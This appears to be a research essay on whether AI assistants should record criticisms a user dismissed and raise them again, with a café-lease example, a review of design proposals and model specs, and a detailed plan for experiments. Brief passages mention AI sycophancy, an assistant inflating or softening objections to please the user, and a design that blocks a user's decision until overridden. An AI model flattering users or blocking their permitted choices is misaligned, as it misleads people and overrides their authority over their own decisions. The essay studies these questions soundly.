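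Suppose the branch will make $50,000 if the rent is affordable and lose $80,000 if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance that it isn't. Opening without checking is worth 0.8 × $50,000 − 0.2 × $80,000, or $24,000 on average. An owner who checks first, using a reliable method, opens only if the rent is affordable, which is worth 0.8 × $50,000, or $40,000 on average. The check is therefore worth $16,000, minus whatever it costs. A reminder that makes the owner five percentage points more likely to check is worth up to $800. A reminder about the branch's name would be worth nothing when the owner is deciding whether to sign the lease, because no name is bad enough to change that decision.

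The wording of the reminder also matters. A neutral one might read: "One question is still open before you sign: can the branch cover the rent? You know your customers better than I do. How much do you expect the branch to take in a normal week? If you've already worked this out, go ahead."

An assistant would annoy most people if it repeated a dismissed criticism by saying, "You still haven't addressed my concern about the rent, which I have raised before. Are you sure you want to proceed?"

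The neutral version treats "it doesn't know my customers" as true and asks the owner for the missing information. The annoying version is about the owner's behaviour, and they can answer "yes" without thinking about the rent. Suggesting that the owner is avoiding the subject because they badly want the branch would be even worse, because the assistant can't know that from a dismissal.

### The nearest existing proposals

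Jain and colleagues, of Intuit and Airbnb, propose *premise governance*, in which a system tracks the premises that justify a decision instead of the objections to it. Each premise is labeled draft, contested, committed or rejected, and it can become committed only when the evidence meets a standard the user has set.

Their example is a physics teacher whose student scores 85% on practice questions, above the teacher's target of 80%, but can't explain why forces come in equal and opposite pairs. The premise that good scores show understanding is therefore contested. The assistant proposes a short test before the student moves on, in which the student has to explain the idea and apply it to a new case.

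If an essential premise is still a draft or contested, the system blocks the decision unless the user overrides the block, and it logs the risk. In the café example, "the branch can cover the rent" would be an essential premise. The owner could still sign, but only after stating that they were going ahead without settling that premise, which is much more forceful than a reminder.

The paper contains no experiment, but one of its predictions is that people will spend less time revisiting questions they have settled, because the system remembers them. This supports keeping a record of objections, which could also reduce nagging. Without a record, an assistant may bring up the rent in every new conversation, even if the owner answered the point weeks ago.

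*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a system that tracks which conclusions rest on which claims. A language model sorts each message into one or more of eight types, such as observing something, supporting a hypothesis or undermining one. A conventional program then updates a map of the claims, labelling each as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links to find every conclusion that depended on it.

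In one scripted scenario, a team is choosing software for editing documents together. Alice picks an option based on three assumptions, including one about whether the team will have long-running documents, and Bob records his disagreement. When that assumption later changes, the system should flag Alice's choice but not an unrelated decision about access. An assistant could use the same method to raise the rent objection again if the owner's forecast of takings fell.

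He and colleagues tested the system mainly on question-answering benchmarks. One gives a model a long stream of facts, replaces 35–40% of them along the way, and asks for the current values. On the simpler questions, accuracy was 46–95% without the system, depending on the model, and 94–98% with it. This is good evidence that software can track which claims still stand. But a replaced fact is much easier to classify than a café owner's "we'll manage", and the benchmarks don't measure how people respond when a system tells them their plan has lost its support.

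A lighter design is an *optional engagement gate*. The assistant shows a small icon when it has a serious counterargument, and the user can ignore it, open it, or first try to guess the counterargument. Guessing might make people think harder than reading would. The gate is still only an idea, and the people most likely to open it are probably those who already look for criticism. Users could also open every counterargument and feel rigorous without changing anything in response.

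Benjamin Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the most developed ethical case for this kind of friction in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), which considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Suppose a user says they want to be vegetarian, but when the adviser later reminds them, they say they don't. The adviser may have misunderstood them, they may have changed their mind, or they may be making excuses for a lapse. The adviser will encourage excuses if it always gives way, and ignore real changes of mind if it never does.

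Lang's answer is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser can ask for a fuller explanation when an apparent change in the user's values is sudden, large and poorly explained. It can't veto or coerce, and it withholds only its agreement that the user's values have changed.

A dismissed objection can have similar explanations. The assistant may have its facts wrong, the owner may now care less about profit, or the owner may be avoiding a subject they know matters. An objection record would follow Lang's approach by keeping the rent question open until the owner gives a reason, while still letting them sign. The comparison isn't exact, because people have special authority about their own values, but the owner has none about whether the branch can pay its rent.

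### The user's right to decide

The café and the money belong to the owner, who may want a second branch for reasons that would never appear in a business plan, such as giving a daughter something to run. An assistant that keeps bringing up the rent could wear the owner down without persuading them.

A single reminder leaves the decision with the owner, who can hardly decide about a risk they have forgotten. Lang argues that there is rarely a neutral way to present information, so designers must choose between better and worse kinds of influence. Dropping an objection as soon as the owner disapproves of it also influences the owner. But Lang warns that people sometimes defer to machines more than they should, even about their own beliefs and values. Lang would have the adviser use restrained, factual messages unless the user asks for something stronger.

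This supports reminding the owner about the rent once and then dropping it, but not using Jain and colleagues' block for an ordinary user, who has no employer or patient to answer to. A hospital or bank might reasonably want the block.

### Reminders when the assistant is wrong

If the owner was right to dismiss the rent objection, a reminder could lead them to accept it by mistake. Suppose that 30 of every 100 dismissed objections are sound, and that reminders lead people to accept 20% of the sound objections and 20% of the unsound ones. People would then correct 6 mistakes and make 14 new ones. If they instead accepted 30% of the sound objections and 10% of the unsound ones, they would correct 9 mistakes and make 7.

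When an assistant raises a dismissed criticism again, it should ask for the user's reason for dismissing it, not for agreement. In a study by Tao and colleagues, students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, but no fewer sound ones, when they had to write reasons for their decisions. The assistant also shouldn't state the objection more strongly the second time, since repeating it adds no evidence.

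The record can also be wrong. An assistant might log an objection as dismissed when the owner answered it twenty messages earlier. Laban and others, cited by He and colleagues, ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations and found that language models performed 39% worse on average when a task was spread over several turns. Those models may be out of date, but users should still be able to read the record and correct it.

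### Irritation and routine

People tend to like an AI less when it disagrees with them, and an owner who tires of the reminders can switch to an assistant that never mentions the rent. The owner would then lose the original objections as well as the reminders. This is a strong argument against frequent reminders, but a weaker one against a single question before a large, irreversible expense, when many people would be glad of a second look.

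Frequent reminders also stop working, because people learn to click past them. An owner who discusses 20 decisions a year, leaves three objections open on each, and sees all three again in four later conversations would get 240 reminders. There might be five if the assistant only raised serious objections, once each, before steps that are hard to reverse. Jain and colleagues' block has the same weakness, since an owner who has to override it every week will soon do so without reading the premise.

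### Privacy

A list of unanswered doubts about someone's business, marriage or health is sensitive. The owner might share an account with a business partner, or a court might order them to hand over the list. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide to OpenAI's latest rules for its models, describes a related case in which a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Similarly, an assistant should raise the rent objection in a private reply to the owner, not in a draft email to the landlord.

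Letting the owner see, edit and delete the record would help, as would deleting it automatically once the decision is made, but neither would remove the problem entirely. Someone who knows that the assistant is keeping a record may ask for less criticism. An owner who deletes the record before meeting an investor may also be hiding something the investor ought to know.

### Who decides what is serious

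If the assistant rates the objections, it may exaggerate them to seem thorough or play them down to please the owner. Wanting to open the branch can bias the owner's own ratings. In the earlier calculation, checking the rent was worth $16,000 because the chance of a problem was 20%. An owner who puts that chance at 1% will value the check at only $800 and may decide it isn't worth doing.

Jain and colleagues want the rating to follow from standards the user has already committed to, rather than from the assistant's opinion. For example, the owner might say at the start that they won't open a branch if the rent is more than 15% of its takings. An objection that the rent will be a quarter of takings is then serious by the owner's own rule. This works best if the owner sets the rule before becoming attached to a particular building, because someone who has already chosen one can pick a limit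 that it meets.

### When other people supply the opposition

Making each person even-handed may be the wrong aim. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) draws on Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. People are good at finding support for their own views and at spotting weaknesses in other people's. In a group that disagrees but wants the truth, one-sided reasoning is therefore an efficient division of labour, in which each member builds the best case for one option and the others attack it.

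De Jong and colleagues propose preparing for a group discussion in three stages. People first come up with their own ideas without AI. A language model then helps them express and support those ideas, even flattering them lightly. Finally, it raises likely counterarguments so that they can rehearse their replies. De Jong and colleagues argue that the model should not act as the judge, because people may defer to its authority and because its objections can feel artificial when it has nothing at stake. They did not test the proposal in an experiment, and the light flattery looks risky given what other studies have found about sycophancy and confidence.

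So if the café owner is about to face a sceptical business partner, the assistant might not need to press them about the rent, because the partner will. The open items in the record would still be useful as a list of questions to prepare for. But this argument depends on someone else opposing the plan. An owner who decides alone, or whose partner is just as keen on the branch, has only the assistant to challenge them. This could become more common if sycophantic assistants make people less inclined to talk to others, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest.

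### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Several parts of the new version bear on recording dismissed criticisms and raising them again. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

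In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage closest to this subject, which covers requests that a person might later regret. The model should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences" or to a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points when appropriate. OpenAI's example is someone about to send an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them go ahead.

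Reminding the owner about the rent seems to fit these rules, but refusing to help with the lease until the owner answers does not. KIberblick describes new rules on memory that add some limits. The model shouldn't mention something from an earlier conversation "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or misunderstood. It should also separate what the user said from what it inferred. It could therefore record that the owner gave no reason for dismissing the rent objection, but not that the owner is in denial. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so "let's leave the rent for now" wouldn't mean that the owner never wants to hear about it again.

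These rules encourage a model to point out overlooked consequences, but they don't settle whether it should return to one the user has rejected, or how many times. The owner didn't overlook the rent, because they read the objection and rejected it. If the owner says "stop bringing up the rent", the model should normally stop, since what it infers about a user's preferences can't override what the user has told it. It is less clear what the model should do if the landlord then doubles the rent.

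Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules than the Model Spec does and, according to Mowshowitz, emphasises character and virtue instead. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, to avoid flattery, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can voice concerns about a plan but should leave the choice to the person. The constitution lets Claude judge how often to repeat a concern, so Claude can treat a concern about a lease differently from one about a logo, but users will find its behaviour harder to predict.

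Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the Spec's new version. In OpenAI's tests against an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those scores average over every kind of rule, so they don't show how often a model abandons a sound objection when a user pushes back.

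### Four ways to offer a record

Most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a company could offer a record of dismissed criticisms in any of several forms.

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always on | Reaches people who would never ask for it | Irritates people and soon becomes routine |
| On request | Never interrupts anyone | People who want to avoid an objection won't ask |
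| Agreed in advance | The user chooses the reminder and its timing | People may decline, or regret agreeing |
| Summary at the end | Brief and easy to ignore | May come weeks before the decision |

Agreeing on reminders in advance looks the most promising. When the owner asks for five objections, the assistant could ask whether to raise any unresolved ones again before the owner signs a lease. The owner hasn't seen the objections yet, so they are choosing a general policy rather than defending the plan against a particular criticism. This also addresses much of the worry about autonomy, because the owner asked for the reminder.

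The owner may still change their mind and want to cancel once they know the reminder will be about the rent. This is a small version of Lang's problem, in which an adviser must choose between what a person wanted earlier and what they want now. Lang would give the earlier, considered choice some weight without making it binding. The assistant could ask once why the owner wants to cancel, then cancel the reminder whatever the answer is.

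A summary at the end is a sensible fallback for people who decline. It takes only a few lines, and it works even if the assistant has no memory between conversations, since the owner can keep a copy. It should put the serious unresolved objections first, because starting with the new name and hours would give the owner one more reason to feel they had dealt with the criticism.

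## How to measure selective uptake and test a remedy

Testing for selective uptake involves three separate questions: whether users treat unwelcome objections more harshly than welcome ones, whether an assistant can detect this, and whether raising dismissed objections again helps. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. The café owner might have dismissed the rent objection for an innocent reason, such as being in a hurry, and a reminder could still help. Or owners might be badly biased, and reminders might only annoy them.

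### Four measures

The first measure is discrimination, the acceptance rate for sound objections minus the rate for flawed ones. In the classroom experiment from *Think Before You Accept*, having to write reasons raised discrimination from 16 points (81% − 65%) to 45 (86% − 41%). A low score doesn't show bias, because a careless person and a biased one can make the same number of mistakes.

The *welcomeness gap* measures bias more directly:

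welcomeness gap = dismissal rate for unwelcome objections − dismissal rate for welcome objections of equal strength

If people dismiss 50% of the objections that count against what they want and 40% of equally strong ones that support it, the gap in dismissal rates is 10 percentage points. But people can also reject an unwelcome objection by giving a weak reason, which counts as an answer, not a dismissal. Researchers should therefore calculate the gap in acceptance rates too.

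The third measure is the change in the log-odds of a person's confidence, where *p*₁ is the probability they gave before the criticism and *p*₂ the one they gave after it:

change = ln[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] − ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)]

The café owner's rise from 70% to 87% is a change of +1.05. Giving all five objections their full weight would have meant a change of about −2.3. Log-odds are better than percentage points for people who start out nearly certain. Going from 97% to 99% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 75%, though the first looks like a tiny change. (An answer of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so researchers have to cap answers at, say, 1% and 99%.)

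This measure requires asking the same probability question before and after the feedback. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people read AI arguments for two answers to a question. They rated their confidence beforehand on five buttons from "I'm just guessing" to "I'm certain", but afterwards gave a probability for each answer, so a change in log-odds can't be calculated.

Where the outcome eventually becomes known, the *Brier score* shows how good the probability was:

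Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the branch succeeds and 0 if it fails, so lower scores are better. An owner who gives an 87% chance of success scores 0.02 if the branch succeeds and 0.76 if it fails. At 70%, the scores are 0.09 and 0.49. The result of a single branch is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, so the score is useful only as an average over many plans.

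A rise in confidence is hard to interpret without knowing whether people's judgments were correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI argue for an answer or two AIs debate it. Among people who began with mainstream views and were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with the single AI and 9.9% with the debate. Confidence alone might have suggested that the single AI was more helpful.

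### Fewer dismissals can be a bad sign

A company testing an objection record might be tempted to count dismissals and declare success if they fall. But people dismiss less when they give in more. Suppose that two versions of a record give these results:

| | Accept sound objections | Accept flawed objections | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No record | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Version that nags | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
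| Version that asks for reasons | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

The nagging version cuts dismissals the most, yet people are no better at telling good objections from bad ones.

A good remedy should raise discrimination, shrink the welcomeness gap and lower the average Brier score. Lowering confidence alone can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose 100 owners each give their branch an 87% chance of success and 80 of the branches succeed. Their average Brier score is about 0.165. An assistant that talked them all down to 60% would raise it to 0.20, which is worse, and some owners might give up plans that would have worked.

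### The missing study

No study appears to have recorded how people responded to each of several AI objections and also measured their confidence in the criticized view before and after seeing them. A study would need at least both measurements to test whether people who accept the harmless objections and dismiss the serious ones end up overconfident.

Several studies have measured part of this. *Think Before You Accept* recorded eight decisions per student but not their confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how certain they were of their final choice and coded which of 201 considerations the chatbot raised, but not how the user responded to each one. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people picked an option, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and could switch after seeing an AI's recommendation. They rated their confidence in their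 own choice only before the advice, and they received one recommendation per decision rather than a list.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report the largest count of item-by-item uptake in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*. They ran an experiment at ICLR, a major AI conference where researchers review each other's papers. An AI system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, usually three or four comments each, pointing out vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks. Reviewers took up 12,222 suggestions, roughly a fifth of the total. ICLR reviewers also rate their confidence when they submit a review, so a similar experiment could test whether uptake varies with confidence.

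The interviews in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) suggest that the link between selective uptake and motivated reasoning is worth studying. Some reviewers ignored the AI's feedback because it was generic, which is a good reason. Others disliked having a machine second-guess them, and one didn't believe the AI because they were confident in their own review. But interviews can't show how common this is, or whether the reviewers' confidence was justified.

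### Giving people a random wish

The missing study has to separate what people want from what they already believe. Owners who want a branch usually also expect it to succeed, so comparing keen owners with reluctant ones wouldn't separate the two. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person wants.

One way to measure motivated reasoning is to give people a financial stake in an outcome they are asked to predict. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people a chart of an asset's past prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. Whatever they predicted, some also received a payment that rose with the later price, while others received one that fell with it. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. The bias was smaller when the chart left less room for doubt, but paying more for accuracy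 didn't reduce it.

Another way is to assign people a side to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where each team got its side by random draw and had 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debate began, debaters had become more likely to believe facts that suited their side, and more confident that their side had the stronger case. These effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation.

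An hour of hearing the other side's arguments in the debate did not bring the two sides noticeably closer together, but afterwards debaters counted more arguments for the other side than they had before. A reminder from an objection record could likewise help people remember an objection without affecting what they believe, so a trial should measure both recall and belief.

### A trial

Researchers could collect files on a dozen real cafés that opened a second branch a few years ago, half of which succeeded. Using several cafés matters, because with only one, any assistant that happened to push people towards the right answer would look wise. The trial could then run as follows:

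1. Everyone reads about one café, chosen at random, and gives the probability that its second branch was still open after two years.
2. A coin toss decides whether each person writes a short case for opening the branch or against it. Those who argue for it win $5 if the branch survived, and those who argue against it win $5 if it closed. Everyone then gives a probability again.
3. A third of the participants chat with an AI assistant about something unrelated. The rest receive the same eight objections, four to opening the branch and four to staying with one café, and can accept, answer, dismiss or ignore each one. Everyone gives a third probability.
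4. A week later, everyone makes a final recommendation and gives a probability with it. Half of those who received objections first see an objection record, which asks about any serious objection they left open.
5. A month after that, everyone gives a last probability and lists the objections they remember.

An objection about high rent is unwelcome to people who argued for the branch and welcome to those who argued against it. Both groups see the same wording and facts, so if the first group dismisses the objection more often, the likely cause is what they want. The second probability is included because arguing a side can itself change people's beliefs before they see any criticism.

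A control group that chats about something unrelated, as in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, shows how much confidence drifts without criticism. A control group matters because some people revise their work even without feedback. In Thakkar and colleagues' experiment, 26.6% of reviewers who got AI feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected for it.

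The assistant should follow a script and shouldn't praise anyone's replies. If it chose its evidence to suit each participant, like the chatbots in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, researchers couldn't distinguish its bias from the participants' own.

To encourage people to report their probabilities honestly, the researchers could use the payment rule from Schwardmann and colleagues, in which the chance of winning a prize is 1 minus the Brier score. Someone who believes the chance of an event is 70% has a 79% chance of the prize if they report 70%, and a 76% chance if they report 87%.

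The trial would be more informative if half of those who receive objections also got two trivial ones about their written case, such as a clumsy opening sentence. Fixing a sentence has no bearing on whether a real branch survived, so any extra confidence in this group would be unjustified. This is the most direct test of the idea that dealing with harmless criticism makes people overconfident.

The other addition is to vary whether the coin toss comes before or after the objections. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that the order of information shouldn't affect an ideal reasoner's final belief. They therefore vary when people learn who has endorsed a proposal, to separate motivated reasoning from ordinary learning. In the café trial, some people could respond to the objections first and have their coin toss afterward.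 If the two sides end up further apart when the toss comes first, the wish probably changed how people read the objections.

### Planting good and bad objections

Half of the objections should be sound and half flawed, and the researchers have to know which are which. In *Think Before You Accept*, one researcher checked 152 of the AI's suggestions by hand and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended. The other five were meant to be sound but had flaws, such as an overstated theory. Sound suggestions are also harder to judge, because whether one helps can depend on the writer's goal.

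Fixed files make this easier, because each objection can be checked against the facts in the file. "Rent would take 30% of expected sales" is sound if the file shows that, and flawed if the file shows 12%. People with no stake in the outcome should rate how strong each objection looks, so that the welcome and unwelcome ones can be matched on apparent strength. The objections should appear in random order, since an early one can affect how much people trust the later ones.

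After responding, participants should say which option each objection counted against, to catch the kind of misreading that Wu and colleagues found.

### How many people

The main comparison at the final recommendation is between people who saw the record and people who received the objections without it. Suppose 50% of people without the record still dismiss a particular sound, unwelcome objection, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

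*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

That makes 1,155 people across the three groups. If a fifth of participants drop out, the trial has to start with about 1,450. The analysis should keep people in the group they were assigned to, even if they never opened the record, because those who open it were probably already willing to reconsider.

Recording several decisions per person adds less information than the total suggests, because some people accept nearly every objection and others accept very few. In the classroom experiment, differences between students accounted for about a third of the variation in acceptance, on the scale the researchers' model used. Each student made eight decisions, so the 1,032 decisions provided only about as much information as 310 independent ones.

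Showing that a record reduces bias takes far more people than showing that it reduces dismissals. If the record cut dismissals of unwelcome objections from 50% to 40% and left dismissals of welcome ones at 40%, the gap between them would shrink from 10 points to zero. Detecting that change with one objection per person would take about 1,520 people in each group, four times as many as detecting the drop in dismissals alone. Fewer people would be needed if everyone judged both kinds of objection, since each person's general habit of accepting or dismissing would largely cancel out.

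### Would a record help?

The best precedent for the remedy comes from law. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a road accident, one as the injured plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages and guessed what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, apparently because they assumed it affected only the other side.

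This suggests that a record should ask the owner to write something about the rent rather than warn them that people tend to ignore bad news. But the experiment was small, and its margins of error mean that listing weaknesses could have narrowed the difference by anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. The instructions also hinted at how students should adjust their guesses, by telling plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and telling defendants the reverse. And the students came up with the weaknesses themselves, whereas a record repeats weaknesses that someone else identified.

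If a record did help, it could be because it repeats the objections or because it shows people how they responded to them. To separate these explanations, a fourth group could see the open objections again without their own earlier responses. If this group did as well as the group that saw the full record, a simple list would be enough, and assistants wouldn't need to keep track of what users dismissed.

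The last measurement is worth taking after a month, since Zimmermann found that the effect of bad news about people's own ability had faded by then. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, AI-written arguments aimed at the belief people had called central to their position still had an effect after a week, and changed their position more durably than arguments aimed at a side issue. So if people take in an objection about the rent at all, its effect may last longer than that of an objection about the name.

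Researchers should also test whether people would tolerate the record or avoid an assistant that reminds them of what is in it. They could use the question from Conlon and Schwardmann, who asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation and acted on the answer for a random 1% of them.

Wanting to win $5 isn't much like wanting to open a second café, so if the first trial worked, a second could recruit real owners with real plans and give a random half of them the record. Researchers can't randomise what those owners want, so this trial would test the remedy but not the bias. Experts who didn't know which owners had the record could judge the objections, and researchers could calculate the Brier scores once the branches' results were known.

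### Can an assistant detect selective uptake?

Outside an experiment, people don't click "dismiss", so software has to infer from the conversation how they responded. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave a language model two transcripts at a time and asked which person was more argumentative, meaning that they disputed, criticised or demanded justification, or whether the two were tied. They paired each transcript at random with 15 others, so each appeared in about 30 comparisons. They did the same for dismissiveness.

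A *Bradley–Terry model* then turns the results into a scale, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses. If two transcripts have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the model picks the first is

*e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

A transcript that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Comparing two transcripts is often easier than rating one out of ten, because the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a seven looks like.

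DiGiuseppe and Robison report no comparison with human labels, so it is unclear how often a person's judgments would have matched the model's. People could judge some of the same pairs to check this. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) built one scale from human comparisons and another from a model's direct scores, then picked out the pairs that the two scales clearly ranked in opposite orders. Reading pairs like these could show whether the model is, for instance, wrongly rating short replies as dismissive.

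A scale like this suits research better than it suits an assistant. It ranks whole conversations, so it can show that one group was more dismissive than another, but an objection record has to say whether this owner answered this point about the rent. For that, software has to label each objection, and researchers can check the labels with two measures:

precision = correctly flagged dismissals / all flagged dismissals

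recall = correctly flagged dismissals / all real dismissals

Suppose two people independently read 1,000 responses to objections, settle their disagreements, and find 200 dismissals. The software flags 220 responses, of which 160 are real dismissals. Its precision is 160/220, or 73%, and its recall is 160/200, or 80%. For reminders, precision probably matters more than recall. Missing a dismissal leaves the owner no worse off than having no record, but a mistaken flag means nagging them about an objection they have already answered.

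Precision also depends on how common dismissals are. If only 50 of the 1,000 responses were dismissals, the same software would catch 40 of them but wrongly flag about 71 others, and its precision would fall to 36%. The human labels should therefore come from ordinary conversations and not only from an experiment designed to provoke dismissals. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their model's ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants, which is reassuring, but a model's ratings can correlate strongly with people's even if it flags far too many responses.

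Even perfect labels wouldn't show that a particular owner is biased. If an unbiased owner receives four welcome and four unwelcome objections, and has a 50% chance of dismissing each one, their welcomeness gap will be 50 points or more about one time in seven. An assistant also can't rerun the conversation with an owner who wants the opposite. It can detect that the rent question is still open, which is enough for a reminder, but it has no good way to detect why.

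### Simulated users

Trials with thousands of people are expensive, so developers may want to test a record on language models that simulate users. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, give a reason to doubt the results of such tests. They repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law.

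The models did not follow the human pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model ranked the experimental conditions exactly as people did, the highest score on any study was 0.53, and most were below 0.3. Only three models answered often enough for a comparison on all four studies, and refusals often depended on what information the model had received. The models' opinions also matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions matched theirs.

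Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so stronger ones might match people better. Giving models a personality might also help, though the evidence is mixed. Pate and colleagues cite work in which models with assigned political identities showed motivated reasoning, but when they gave some of their models demographic details for one of the studies, those models still didn't match people. A developer could also tell a model to play an owner who is attached to the plan and brushes off bad news. But the simulated owner would then dismiss the rent objection because it was instructed to, so a test on it wouldn't show how many real owners do the same.

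The finding also matters for trials with human participants, because some people who take online surveys let an AI answer for them. If the AI doesn't share the human bias, its answers will make the welcomeness gap look smaller than it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison ended their survey with an optional coding task that is easy for a language model but that few people attempt. They excluded anyone who finished the task in under seven seconds.

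Simulated users are still useful for testing the software, because the developer knows how they were told to respond to each objection. For example, a developer can instruct a model to answer three objections, dismiss two and ignore one, then check whether the software records all six correctly.
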